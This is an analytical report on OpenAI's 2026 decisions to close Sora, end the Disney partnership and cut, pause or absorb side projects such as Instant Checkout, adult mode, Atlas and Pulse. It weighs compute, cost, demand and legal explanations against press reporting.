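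The lemonade-stand objection is a good reason to doubt the levels in Ramp's data but a much weaker reason to doubt the trend. Large contracts missing from the data in February were missing in April too, and Ramp's customers can't have changed enough in two months to produce a ten-point rise. Anthropic also reported that its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in April. Ramp sells software for controlling AI bills, so it benefits when companies worry about them, but it has no obvious reason to favor Anthropic.

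Anthropic passed OpenAI in this index only in April, after OpenAI had closed the Sora app, so this can't have been a reason for the decision. In March, executives could see that Anthropic was still behind but growing very fast.

### The staff meeting of March 2026

Simo spoke to the whole company in the week of 9 March, and the Wall Street Journal reported her remarks on 16 March. "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests," she said. She called Anthropic's success a "wake-up call" and told staff that the company was acting "as if it's a code red". Altman and Chen were reviewing the projects to decide which mattered least, and employees would hear the results within weeks.

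Reuters could not verify the Journal's account (*OpenAI to cut back on side projects to focus on core business*, 2026). But The Information also reported the meeting, and CNBC obtained a partial transcript, so there is little reason to doubt the substance of the account.

The December and March orders had conflicting priorities, although The Next Web describes everything from the December memo onward as one long retreat. In December Altman wanted to make ChatGPT more popular with the general public and was willing to delay some work on agents to do it. Simo wanted business customers in March, and agents were the way to win them. Staff who had spent the winter making ChatGPT friendlier now heard that the company had to "nail productivity".

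She also said that OpenAI would turn its customers into "high-compute users" by making ChatGPT a productivity tool, according to CNBC's transcript as cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Targets Q4 IPO as ChatGPT Pivots to Enterprise Applications*. Heavier use could make sense even for a company short of chips, because a business will pay far more for an hour of an agent's work than for a chatbot's answer. If the plan worked, it would worsen OpenAI's shortage, and the company would give up more money by keeping chips on less profitable products.

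Some of the difficulty was organizational. Quartz reported that people who had worked at OpenAI described strategic confusion, with compute moving unpredictably between teams. The Sora group was part of the research division even though it ran a consumer app. At the time of the meeting, OpenAI still planned to put video generation into ChatGPT, so it seemed more likely that the app would be absorbed into ChatGPT than that Sora would disappear.

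OpenAI applied the term "side quests" loosely. It had started some retreats before the meeting. It pulled back from selling goods directly inside ChatGPT a couple of weeks before the Journal's report, according to Peers in *OpenAI, Musk and Focus*, while work on Jony Ive's hardware continued. In April, Simo led the surprise purchase of TBPN, a technology podcast, which Palazzolo considered unconventional for someone trying to stamp out distractions. A podcast needs hardly any chips, so the purchase was much more consistent with saving compute than with keeping the company focused.

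Codex was the project Simo most wanted to protect. She wrote on X that it had passed two million weekly active users, roughly four times as many as in January. OpenAI's February offer of free access and higher limits had contributed to the growth. By early April the count was three million. These figures don't show how many users paid or how many would stay once the offer ended.

### The first super app plan

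On 19 March Simo sent employees a memo outlining a plan to combine ChatGPT, Codex and the Atlas browser in a single desktop application, the super app. "We realized we were spreading our efforts across too many apps and stacks," she wrote, as quoted in DesignRush's *OpenAI's 'Superapp' For Desktop*. A stack is the set of software layers underneath an app. With three apps on three stacks, engineers may have to build the same feature or fix the same fault three times. Simo said this fragmentation had slowed OpenAI down and made it harder to reach the quality it wanted. Brockman was to oversee the product changes for the time being, and he took over the rest of Simo's products two weeks later, when she went on medical leave.

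OpenAI launched its super app in July, on the day Simo stepped down. In March it was still mostly an idea about Codex. For *Inside OpenAI's super app plan*, Heath (2026) interviewed the people running Codex, who saw a coding agent as a general worker. Thibault Sottiaux, the head of Codex, expected the change he had seen in programming to reach all office work within six months. He said he got more coding done than ever without writing a line himself. Alexander Embiricos, the product lead, wanted ChatGPT's 900 million users to have the same agent without learning anything new or choosing between modes. Heath noted that Anthropic had already done something similar with Cowork.

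John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, thought the super app was "dumb" and blamed Simo's years at Facebook. In *Business Insider Profiles Fidji Simo, OpenAI’s ‘CEO of Applications’* (2026), he argued that Facebook can make its app worse and keep its users because their friends are all there, but ChatGPT has no such hold on anyone. In his view, Claude and Gemini were already close to ChatGPT in popularity, and "people will just switch". If he meant audience size, he overstated Claude's popularity, but the fall in ChatGPT's web share supports his point about switching.

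### Whether OpenAI should have kept experimenting

Evans had a more basic objection, which followed from his defense of the 2025 experiments as a search for something more lasting than a model. He wrote that focusing on coding and business software still left OpenAI without a known advantage over its competitors. He called the leading models commodities, though he acknowledged that they are very hard to make, as computer chips are. If he is right, a well-funded rival could match even excellent work on a model and coding agent within months.

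Simo answered, in a post reproduced by Briefly, that companies go through "phases of exploration and phases of refocus" and need both. She said that when a new bet starts to work, as Codex had, the company should commit more to it. This is reasonable on OpenAI's own terms, because Altman had compared the company to a portfolio of startups, and an investor with one is supposed to put more money into the winners and stop funding the losers. By March Sora had lost more than half its peak daily users, and Codex had quadrupled in under three months.

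Analysts who spoke to Tech Brew argued that business software was the durable advantage Evans was looking for. Arun Chandrasekaran of the research firm Gartner said that business customers bring in larger and more predictable revenue, and that the return on coding tools is easier to see. Mitch Ashley of the research firm Futurum Group said consumer AI was becoming a commodity while lasting revenue was building up in the enterprise market.

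Ramp's data make that hard to accept. Its economist, Ara Kharazian, wrote that switching between Codex and Claude Code costs a business almost nothing, and that newcomers were overtaking market leaders in months. Anthropic had quadrupled its customers in a year, but in such a market it could lose them again. Kharazian also thought the two coding agents were roughly equal and that Codex was cheaper, yet businesses kept choosing Anthropic. He wondered whether the reason was cultural, since Claude had become fashionable after a public backlash against OpenAI's agreement with the Defense Department. If so, moving engineers from video to Codex would do little to change businesses' preference.

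OpenAI did have one good short-term reason to shift chips to Codex, which was the chance to win customers Anthropic couldn't serve while its capacity was short. According to Ramp, Anthropic was turning customers away that spring for lack of capacity, and all its plans had usage limits. OpenAI probably had more compute than Anthropic and a comparable, cheaper product.

That justifies moving quickly, but it doesn't answer Evans, because a competitor's temporary shortage doesn't give OpenAI a lasting advantage. OpenAI's better answer was ChatGPT's audience, which Anthropic couldn't copy. Embiricos planned to use that audience by giving all those people an agent, and the plan's success depended on whether they would stay with ChatGPT long enough to find a use for one. Evans's argument also gives OpenAI a reason to keep looking for new products, but not to keep paying for Sora, a video app that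 most of its users had already left.

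## 24 March 2026: the decision to close Sora

OpenAI was still adding features to Sora in the week before it announced the closure. On 12 March it gave API customers longer clips, sharper video and a way to extend existing videos, and on 19 March it added an editor to the app and the website, according to TechInformed (2026). On 23 March it published a blog post about using Sora safely, and the next day, a Tuesday, it announced the closure.

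Executives had been debating Sora's future for some time, according to a Reuters report in BusinessWorld's *OpenAI drops AI video tool Sora, startling Disney*, but some of the Sora team learned of the decision only on Tuesday morning. The new editor is therefore weak evidence of a sudden change of mind, because the people who built it may not have known that executives were considering a closure.

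### What ended and when

Sam Altman told employees that OpenAI would wind down all the products that used its video models. The Sora team's later post on X made the decision look narrower, saying farewell to "the Sora app" and promising to announce dates for the app and the API soon.

| Product | What OpenAI decided | Closing date announced |
|---|---|---|
| Sora app | Close it | 26 April 2026 |
| Sora website | Close it | 26 April 2026 |
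| Sora API | Close it after six months' notice | 24 September 2026 |
| Video generation in ChatGPT | Cancel the plan | None, as it had not launched |

OpenAI said it would not support video in ChatGPT, according to Axios and the Wall Street Journal's first story on the closure, which is quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI to Discontinue Sora App, Video Platform*. Some reports, including Gadget Review's *OpenAI Kills Sora After Disney Drops $1 Billion AI Partnership* (2026), wrongly said that video generation would move there. The mistake is understandable, because OpenAI had announced about two weeks earlier that it would build Sora into ChatGPT, according to heise online's *OpenAI surprisingly discontinues video AI Sora*.

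The notice to developers also shows that OpenAI was leaving video generation altogether. *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of the models and services it is retiring from the API, normally includes recommended replacements. When OpenAI retired its older image generators, for example, it pointed developers to newer ones. It recommended no replacement for Sora 2, Sora 2 Pro or the Videos API that ran them.

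OpenAI gave developers exactly six months' notice, the minimum it promises for generally available models, and gave users of the app and website 33 days. The difference makes sense because companies that have built Sora into their software need time to find another supplier and rewrite their code. The longer notice also meant that OpenAI had to keep using some chips to generate video until September.

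Users could request a copy of their videos through an export page and get an email when it was ready. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* still offered exports after the app had closed, but urged people to save their work as soon as possible. The company said it might offer a final export window, with notice by email, and would then permanently delete all data associated with a person's use of Sora. It gave no date for the deletion. People who had bought credits for extra videos could spend them on Codex, and the page referred anyone who wanted a refund to the refund rules for ChatGPT subscriptions.

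### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI's statement to reporters announced the end of the app and the API, then mentioned focus and growing demand for compute, but only to introduce the news that the Sora research team "continues to focus on world simulation research to advance robotics". Read literally, the statement presents demand for compute as background to the team's research and gives no reason for the closures. CNN's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video app just months after launch* reported a further, clearer comment, in which OpenAI said it had to make trade-offs on products with high compute costs.

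World simulation means building models that predict how physical scenes change. A model that has learned from video how objects behave might, for example, help a robot predict what will happen if it grips a glass too hard. The Sora team had described its work in similar terms in February 2024, so for the researchers the focus on world simulation was partly a return to the original project. But that focus doesn't explain why OpenAI stopped selling video. This research also uses chips, so OpenAI could not have freed all those the Sora group had been using.

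In his note to staff, Altman put more emphasis on what would replace Sora, writing that the company was focusing on AI agents, according to Bloomberg's account in The Week's *OpenAI*. He explained more fully in his first interview after the announcement, on the podcast *Mostly Human*, which TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating* reported at length.

Altman compared the decision to one OpenAI had made for GPT-3, the language model it released in 2020. He said the company had closed several projects then, including robotics, to put its chips and researchers into the one that mattered most, even though many of its projects were going well. He thought the next generation of models and the agents they could run called for a similar decision, which he said he had not expected three or six months earlier. He said OpenAI needed to concentrate its compute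 and product staff on "automated researchers and companies".

When chips are scarce, this reasoning can justify closing even a profitable product. It is also a flattering explanation, since a chief executive would much rather say that he sacrificed a good product for a great one than that the product was losing money and users. Altman said he loved Sora, but it wasn't doing well by March, so the comparison with GPT-3 doesn't work.

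Altman had set a different test when OpenAI launched the app. He wrote that most users, looking back over six months, should feel that Sora had made their lives better. If they didn't, OpenAI would make big changes, and if those failed, it would close the service. The blogger Reece (2026) noted that the closure came almost exactly six months later and praised OpenAI for not dragging it out. But OpenAI's March statement did not say whether Sora had improved users' lives. The timing is probably a coincidence, since the company had just been planning to offer video to ChatGPT's much larger audience.

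### What the Wall Street Journal reported

Jin and Toonkel's Journal article of 29 March gave the most detailed account of the decision. Besides the losses of roughly $1 million a day and an audience that had halved and stayed flat, it reported two facts that OpenAI had left out of its explanation, one about a new language model and the other about a new video model.

The language model had the code name Spud. Axios, citing The Information, reported that OpenAI had finished the model's initial development by 24 March and intended to use it for coding and business products. According to Jin and Toonkel, OpenAI had moved chips from Sora to Spud before it announced the closure, so it already had a use for the capacity that closing Sora would free. It can't have moved all the chips by then, because the app stayed open for another month.

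The Sora team had proposed a new model that would generate video inside ChatGPT, possibly as an alternative to the separate app. Training it would have been expensive, and OpenAI canceled the run before it began and gave up on video generation as a product. By then Sora 2 Pro ranked well behind models from ByteDance, Kling, xAI and Google, and without a new model Sora was likely to fall further behind.

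Running video generation in ChatGPT would also have been expensive, even after training. If 1% of its 900 million weekly users had each made one ten-second clip a week, at the $1.30 per clip that Mathivanan estimated for Sora 2, the 9 million clips would have cost $11.7 million a week. That is about $1.7 million a day, more than Sora was reportedly losing. A newer model might have been cheaper to run, and OpenAI could have set strict limits or charged for clips.

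Other reporters heard similar complaints about chips. A person with knowledge of the matter told Reuters that Sora left other teams with less computing power. The Information, quoted in Parekh's *AI*, reported that employees had called the app a drag on computing resources while competition was growing. The Journal's first story, summarized in PetaPixel's *OpenAI Kills Sora and Loses Disney’s $1B Investment* (2026), said some employees were surprised by how much OpenAI had spent on Sora when demand seemed so low. This fits the later report that Sora's share of chips surprised researchers who saw it on an internal dashboard.

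These accounts agree, but they may not be fully independent, because the same unnamed employees could have spoken to more than one publication. People on other teams also had a reason to think Sora was wasting chips, since they wanted the chips themselves. Their complaints are good evidence of a dispute inside OpenAI but weaker evidence of how large Sora's share of the chips was.

### The Disney agreement

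The closure also ended Sora's most important partnership. On 11 December 2025, Disney and OpenAI announced a three-year license that would let Sora users make short videos with more than 200 characters from Disney, Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars. OpenAI (2025) described them as "animated, masked and creature characters" and said the agreement excluded actors' likenesses and voices. Users would also be able to generate images of the characters in ChatGPT, and Disney+ would stream a selection of the fans' videos.

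Disney was also going to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and receive warrants, which are rights to buy more shares in the future on agreed terms. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reported that OpenAI would pay for the use of Disney's characters entirely in stock warrants, not cash. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* adds that OpenAI would train its models on Disney footage, but the companies' announcement does not include that term.

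Under the deal, Disney also agreed to become a major customer of OpenAI's API, use it to build new features for Disney+, and give ChatGPT to its employees. The companies were working on a pilot for using Sora in Disney's own productions. Disney planned to use it for marketing campaigns, special effects, and rough versions of scenes before filming.

In December, OpenAI said the Disney deal still depended on detailed contracts, approval by both boards and the usual closing conditions. People familiar with the matter told Reuters in March that the deal had never closed. They also said no money had changed hands, as did a source who spoke to Axios. Headlines about OpenAI losing Disney's billion dollars are therefore slightly misleading.

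Accounts of how Disney found out differ:

- Altman said he told Bob Iger, who had recently stepped down as Disney's chief executive, and Iger's successor, Josh D'Amaro, in advance.
- Reuters reported that a Disney team met OpenAI staff on Monday evening to work on a Sora project and learned 30 minutes after the meeting that OpenAI was dropping Sora. One person familiar with the matter called it "a big rug-pull".
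- Jin and Toonkel reported that many Disney executives had less than an hour's notice before the public announcement on Tuesday.

These accounts could all be true if Altman told the two chief executives first, the project team heard on Monday evening and most other executives found out on Tuesday. Even so, OpenAI let its partner's staff keep working on a product it was about to close. It may have wanted to prevent a leak, but the secrecy hurt the people doing the joint work.

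Disney said publicly that it respected OpenAI's decision "to exit the video generation business" and would keep working with AI platforms that respected intellectual property and creators' rights. Gadget Review reported that Disney had withdrawn because of concerns about protecting its characters, and the headline said that OpenAI closed Sora after Disney left. Reuters and Axios instead reported that OpenAI's decision to close Sora ended the deal.

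The two companies kept talking about other ways to work together, and Altman said D'Amaro's first words to him were "I get it". But TheWrap reported that Disney was reconsidering its plans to buy API services and ChatGPT for its staff. This was awkward for OpenAI, which had just told employees to concentrate on business customers, because Disney was a large business customer that wanted video. If OpenAI had only been choosing business over consumer products, it could have closed the social app and kept the Disney pilot.

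### Why OpenAI closed it

Reporters have attributed the closure to Sora's cost, a shortage of chips, weak demand, and legal and reputational risk. Sora had all of these problems, so their existence does little to show which of them led to the closure. But different problems would have led OpenAI to do different things, so each explanation can be compared with what the company did.

If the losses were the main problem, OpenAI should have tried harder to reduce them before closing Sora. It had already cut the free allowance, and it could also have ended free clips, raised prices or kept only the API, where customers paid for every video. Instead it closed the API too. A clip that sold for $1 cost an estimated $1.30 to make, so raising the price by about a third would have covered the cost of the chips, if customers had accepted it.

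OpenAI could also afford the losses. At $1 million a day, Sora lost $365 million a year, less than 1% of the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI had committed to computing for 2026. The losses counted against Sora, but OpenAI kept the app going for five months after Bill Peebles called the economics "completely unsustainable" in October, and made a three-year agreement with Disney during that time.

Weak demand explains the end of the app quite well. Downloads and daily use had fallen a long way, and industry sources told The Verge that Sora was lagging behind competing video models. But weak demand does not explain why OpenAI also canceled the plan it had until two weeks before the closure, which was to put the model where people already were. A larger audience would not have solved the problem, because OpenAI was losing money on the clips. Weak demand did make Sora easier to close, since fewer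 than 500,000 people a day were still using the app and ending it would not upset a large share of OpenAI's customers.

A shortage of chips explains more of what happened. It explains why OpenAI ended video everywhere, even for paying customers, since every clip uses chips wherever people make it. It also explains the timing, because OpenAI was then preparing Spud, another project that needed capacity. Tangermann, in *The Real Reason OpenAI Shut Sora Down Is a Warning*, drew the same conclusion from the Journal's reporting and dismissed both the bills and the legal problems as motives. Most of Sora's costs were for chips, so he separates the bills from the shortage too sharply, but he was right that OpenAI's main concern was what else it could do with the chips.

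The main difficulty with this explanation is that the saving was small. Sora's reported loss of $1 million a day would cover the rent on only about 21,000 chips, a little over 1% of what OpenAI had. That many chips would help a coding product short of capacity, but would hardly justify abandoning a whole field and a partner like Disney. OpenAI was also willing to leave the API running for six more months, which it would have been reluctant to do if it had urgently needed the chips serving Sora's existing customers.

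OpenAI probably saved more than 1% of the chips by closing Sora, because it also canceled the training run for a new video model. By March, it could not keep its place in video without training that model and serving it to ChatGPT's users, and both would have taken chips that Spud and Codex could use. OpenAI therefore had to choose between a much larger commitment to video and none. This is an inference from the order of events, since OpenAI has not said how many chips the new model would have needed, but it explains why the company closed the API and canceled video in ChatGPT at the same time as it closed the app.

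Legal and reputational risk is the hardest explanation to reconcile with how OpenAI closed Sora. Celebrity estates and studios had complained, some employees feared for the brand, and Axios argued that a stock-market listing would be easier without Sora's copyright disputes. But a company trying to escape a legal danger would normally act quickly, and OpenAI gave developers the full six months' notice, even though its rules for retiring models allow a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons.

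OpenAI also kept products with similar risks. Its image generator can raise many of the same problems with copyrighted characters and real people's faces, and the company was moving developers to a newer version in June. Families were suing OpenAI over harm that they said followed long conversations with ChatGPT, which the company was making the center of its business. Axios noted that agents acting on a user's behalf would create new questions of liability that no court had tested. OpenAI was willing to accept legal risk when it thought a product was valuable enough. The risk was probably one more argument against Sora, which had few defenders left.

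OpenAI did not cite safety as a reason for the closure in its statement, nor did Altman in the remarks TheWrap reported. He handed oversight of safety and security to other executives the same day, but that was a separate decision. OpenAI's blog post of 23 March also suggests that safety was not the reason. Field (2026), in *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator, civil society critiques lack of redress*, quotes its promise to "strengthen Sora's guardrails", which would be a strange promise if the company had decided that guardrails could not make Sora safe enough.

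### Sam Gregory on the damage to trust

Sam Gregory is the executive director of Witness, a nonprofit that works against deceptive AI and deepfakes. He told The Verge that he was not sorry to lose a tool for making "AI slop", but he was infuriated by the absence of a safety reason for the closure. He said companies seemed to change course for business reasons and not because of the harm they had done.

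Gregory's larger complaint was that in six months OpenAI had made it normal for people to be unsure about what they saw in their feeds, because Sora let anyone produce a realistic clip quickly. He thought this mattered for casual comedy as well as for footage of the conflict in Iran, and said the consequences "will reverberate even if the app is gone." Someone who has seen many convincing fakes may believe the next one, or may dismiss a real recording of an attack as another fake.

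It is hard to say how much of this damage came from Sora. Other companies were selling realistic video generators before the closure, and several ranked above Sora 2 Pro. If OpenAI had never released the app, people would still have had good reason to doubt what they saw. But Sora probably brought the problem to many people sooner, because it put a video generator in a free app that spread quickly.

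Gregory's claim about what the closure could repair is better supported. Copies of Sora videos remained on other platforms, and people could still make new fakes without Sora. Vibes, Meta's feed of AI-made video, was still running when OpenAI announced the closure, and Pixel Envy noted that people were already abusing it.

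## March to May 2026: the other projects cut, paused, absorbed or kept

Sora seems to have been the only released product that OpenAI dropped completely that spring. OpenAI put one other "side quest" on hold before launch, narrowed another, and moved the functions of several more into ChatGPT or Codex, though reporters often list these projects as killed. It also kept a hardware device that looked more like a distraction than most of the projects it cut.

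### From checkout to product browsing

OpenAI handed the payment step in ChatGPT shopping back to merchants on 24 March, the day it announced the end of Sora. It had launched Instant Checkout the previous September to let Americans buy from Etsy sellers without leaving ChatGPT, and had planned to add Shopify merchants and baskets with several items, according to TechInformed. Under the new arrangement, a user can describe a chair or upload a photo of one, compare prices and reviews side by side, and pay through the merchant's own checkout, according to OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026). Walmart built an app inside ChatGPT where customers can link their accounts, use its loyalty program and pay Walmart directly.

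OpenAI's stated reason was that the first version "did not offer the level of flexibility" it wanted. Several people who had worked on the project told Modern Retail (2026) and other outlets that it did not drive sales. The Information reported that OpenAI staff had realized people were using ChatGPT to research products but not to buy them.

Low sales may also partly reflect a shortage of sellers, though Etsy's sellers had been available from the start. On 3 March, Shopify's president said that only about a dozen Shopify merchants were selling through AI tools of any kind, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*. Three weeks later, a Shopify executive wrote in OpenAI's announcement that millions of Shopify merchants were "open for business in ChatGPT". Both statements can be true, because ChatGPT can show products from Shopify's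 whole catalog while the sale takes place in the merchant's own store.

TechInformed found that OpenAI's documentation still offered Instant Checkout to approved partners. Scaling back the feature probably saved little computing power, because the model is used to find and compare products, and OpenAI was extending those functions to all its free users the same week.

### The adult mode

On 25 March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had indefinitely paused "adult mode", a feature that would have let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. Sam Altman announced it in October 2025 as a way to "treat adult users like adults". OpenAI first planned to release it that December, then postponed it to the first quarter of 2026.

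The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that all three groups objected to the feature. Some employees could not see how it served OpenAI's mission of developing AI that benefits humanity. Advisers feared that users would form unhealthy emotional attachments, and one warned of a "sexy suicide coach". Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with little upside. OpenAI already faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and that week it listed them among the main risks to its business in a document for investors.

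Engineers also had trouble building the feature. They had trained their models to avoid sexual content, and when they used data that included it, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out.

Keeping children out was also a problem. OpenAI relied on software that estimates a user's age, and The Next Web puts its error rate at about 10% of users. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* gives a more useful figure, reporting that the software mistook minors for adults in about 12% of cases. With 100 million underage users a week, that would give around 12 million children access to the feature. Requiring more certainty before treating anyone as an adult would have let fewer children through, but OpenAI would then have shut out more adults or had to ask them for identity documents.

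It is hard to tell which objection decided the matter. The Next Web suggests that the investors' objections may have, but the advisers had already opposed the plan unanimously, and OpenAI had missed two release dates. The company told the Financial Times that it wanted to do "long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachments" before deciding. That explanation does not involve chips, and it leaves open a later release. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* calls the plan "indefinitely" abandoned, which is slightly stronger than OpenAI's own statement. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests.

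### OpenAI for Science and the departures of 17 April

OpenAI for Science lasted about seven months as a separate group. Kevin Weil, who had been OpenAI's chief product officer, announced it in September 2025. In January 2026 the company launched Prism, a web app for scientists to work with AI. On 17 April, Weil wrote that it was his last day, "as OpenAI for Science is being decentralized into other research teams".

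OpenAI moved Prism's team of roughly ten people under Thibault Sottiaux, the head of Codex, who was to build Prism's functions into the Codex desktop app. It spread the rest of the science staff among its product, research and infrastructure teams, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Executive Kevin Weil Is Leaving the Company*. A spokesperson told WIRED that the changes were part of an effort to unify the company's business and product strategy.

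The Next Web's *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI* calls "decentralised" a euphemism for dismantlement. That is a fair description of the group, which no longer had a leader, a team or a product of its own, but less so of the research. Within a day of Weil's departure, OpenAI had released GPT-Rosalind, a series of models for life scientists, and the spokesperson said the company remained committed to speeding up scientific discovery. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted the science work to happen inside the groups that build its models and products. This could help scientists if their needs influence the main models, but it leaves them competing for attention with programmers and office workers, who bring in much more money.

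By August, Weil was raising money for an AI science startup at a valuation of at least $750 million, according to *Former OpenAI chief product officer seeks a valuation* (Sunil, 2026).

Bill Peebles, the head of Sora, and Srinivas Narayanan, the chief technology officer for enterprise applications, also announced their departures that day. Peebles left nine days before the app closed. The Next Web's May article on the reorganization wrongly calls Weil the head of Sora. WIRED and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026) both report that Weil led science and Peebles led Sora.

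Neither Weil nor Peebles criticized the cuts in the parts of their farewell posts that reporters quoted. Weil called his time at the company "mind-expanding". Peebles came closer to defending exploratory research, crediting Sora with "a huge amount of investment in video across the industry". That is an argument for the value of the work, but a weak one for OpenAI to keep funding it, because much of that investment went into rival models that had since overtaken Sora. Tim Brooks, who had led the project with Peebles, had left for Google DeepMind and later moved to Meta.

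Narayanan had spent three years helping to ship ChatGPT and the API. He ran engineering for business customers, the part of the company that OpenAI most wanted to expand, so his departure was not a case of OpenAI abandoning someone's research. The Decoder's *OpenAI loses three executives in one swoop* reports that he wanted to take care of his parents before choosing his next job.

Weil and Peebles had each been running something much like a startup, but Altman had recently written in a blog post that OpenAI was "now a major platform, not a scrappy startup" and had to be more predictable.

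### Atlas and Pulse

OpenAI planned to add Atlas to the super app in stages. MacRumors (2026) reported in March that the company would first extend Codex to office tasks beyond programming, then add ChatGPT and the Atlas browser, and leave the ChatGPT phone app unchanged. On 9 July, OpenAI announced that it would discontinue Atlas as a separate browser and gave users a month to leave.

The new ChatGPT desktop app has a built-in browser with tabs, downloads, a password manager and autofill. Agents can also use a second browser that runs on OpenAI's servers. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) reasonably describes the change as a reshuffle and not a retreat from browsing. By late August, ChatGPT Work could carry out tasks on some websites that require a login, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*.

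People who used Atlas as their everyday browser would have to move their bookmarks themselves. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* explains how to import them into Chrome and suggests trying ChatGPT's Chrome extension. OpenAI had launched Atlas to control the program through which people reach the web, and it was now sending its users back to Google's browser. However, it no longer had to maintain a separate browser, with the constant security updates that requires, for a small audience.

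The same happened to Pulse in June. OpenAI had released it in September 2025 as a preview for Pro subscribers, and Altman delayed it, along with other projects, in his December memo. Every night it did research based on a user's past chats and, with permission, their email and calendar, then showed the results in the morning as a set of cards. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) describes it as a way for ChatGPT to start the conversation instead of waiting for a question.

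OpenAI gave Pro users two weeks' notice and told them to use scheduled tasks, which run when the user has asked for something specific. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pulse* explains that people found such help most useful when it was personal, led to action and stayed under their control. Scheduled tasks may also be cheaper to run, since ChatGPT doesn't have to predict each night what every user might like to read. In August OpenAI let free users have up to three active tasks, each running at most once a day. Many more people could now get a daily briefing than when only Pro subscribers had Pulse, so it would be misleading to say that OpenAI killed it.

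It is unclear what became of the shopping and health agents that the December memo also delayed. The March shopping features do part of a shopping agent's job, and ChatGPT Work can handle errands on websites, but OpenAI did not present either as the delayed product. The Next Web's May and July lists of abandoned projects don't mention health products, so the health agent seems more likely to have been delayed than canceled. GPT-Rosalind isn't evidence either way, because it is for researchers rather than people asking about their own health.

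### Advertising and the hardware device

Altman had delayed advertising in his December memo, but OpenAI kept the project and was still testing ads in late March. Axios saw the ads as a way to impress potential investors. They also made sense for a company short of chips, because an ad brings in money from a conversation that OpenAI would have paid for anyway.

OpenAI delayed its planned hardware device. It bought Jony Ive's startup, io Products, for $6.5 billion in 2025 and originally hoped to ship a device by the end of 2026. MacRumors (2026) reported that OpenAI told a court in February 2026 that it would not ship a device before the end of February 2027 and had not yet made any packaging or marketing materials. The filing was part of a trademark case brought by the audio startup iyO, and OpenAI also said it would not use the name "io".

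OpenAI kept its hardware project. *Sam Altman and Jony Ive formed a dream team to reinvent hardware* (Forlini and Herrera, 2026) reports that by July the hardware group had more than 400 employees and had settled the design of its first device. Bloomberg's reporting, summarized in TechSpot's *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker* (2026), describes a speaker that has moving parts and will cost more than $300.

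The case for the device is that OpenAI no longer clearly has the best models, and people with an OpenAI speaker at home have a reason to keep using its models even when a rival's are just as good. No other company can cut off OpenAI's access to those customers, either. This is close to Benedict Evans's defense of the 2025 experiments. But people have to want the speaker first. Forlini and Herrera point to the Humane AI Pin, a device worn on clothing, which flopped after its makers raised $241 million.

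Apple has sued OpenAI over the device, alleging that two former Apple employees took confidential information about suppliers and unreleased products. OpenAI said it knew of no evidence that the claims had merit. In October the judge said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction, and OpenAI offered not to use the disputed information while the case continued, according to AppleInsider's *OpenAI swears it won't use the Apple trade secrets* (2026). Later that month he ordered OpenAI to give Apple more details about its recruitment and its employees' devices, as AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026) reports. Saurabh Vishnubhakat, a law professor at Cardozo, told Forlini and Herrera that the suit was more likely to slow and reshape the project than to end it. OpenAI might have to redo engineering work, for example, or replace a supplier.

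### Whether one rule explains the list

| Project | Purpose | Decision | Date | Stated reason | Source | Latest status by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant Checkout | Buying goods inside ChatGPT | Narrowed to product browsing | 24 March 2026 | Too little flexibility | OpenAI | Browsing in ChatGPT, payment mostly through merchants |
| Adult mode | Erotic chats for adults | Paused before launch | Reported 25 March 2026 | Need for long-term research | The Next Web | No launch date in September |
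| OpenAI for Science | AI tools for researchers | Split up | 17 April 2026 | Unified strategy | WIRED | Staff spread among other teams |
| Prism | Workspace for scientists | Absorbed | 17 April 2026 | Unified strategy | WIRED | Team moved to Codex |
| Atlas | Web browser | Absorbed | Planned March, announced 9 July 2026 | Better browsing inside ChatGPT | OpenAI | Closed 9 August |
| Pulse | Daily briefings | Delayed, then absorbed | December 2025, June 2026 | More control for users | OpenAI | Replaced by scheduled tasks |
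| Shopping and health agents | Help with purchases and health | Delayed | December 2025 | Priority for ChatGPT | Associated Press | Unclear |
| Advertising | Income from free and low-cost users | Delayed, then kept | December 2025, in testing by March 2026 | Priority for ChatGPT (for the delay) | Axios | In testing when last reported, in March |
| Hardware device | A home for OpenAI's models outside phones and computers | Kept | New shipping date given in February 2026 | None given | MacRumors | In development, not due before the end of February 2027 |

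Greg Brockman said OpenAI narrowed its range of products because it was short of compute. That explains the decision on Sora well and the one on Pulse fairly well, since Pulse did research every night for everyone who had it turned on. It doesn't explain most of the others. Taking a payment needs hardly any AI chips, and an erotic conversation should need about as many as any other conversation of the same length. Prism had a staff of ten. Atlas's agents did use chips, but OpenAI moved them into a product with a far larger audience, where they would probably use more.

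Expected revenue explains more of the decisions. Instant Checkout sold little, investors expected small returns from the adult mode, and advertising could bring in income from people who paid little or nothing. But expected revenue doesn't easily explain keeping the device, which will earn nothing before 2027. OpenAI can't recover the $6.5 billion purchase price by canceling the project, but continuing means paying more than 400 people and setting up manufacturing from scratch.

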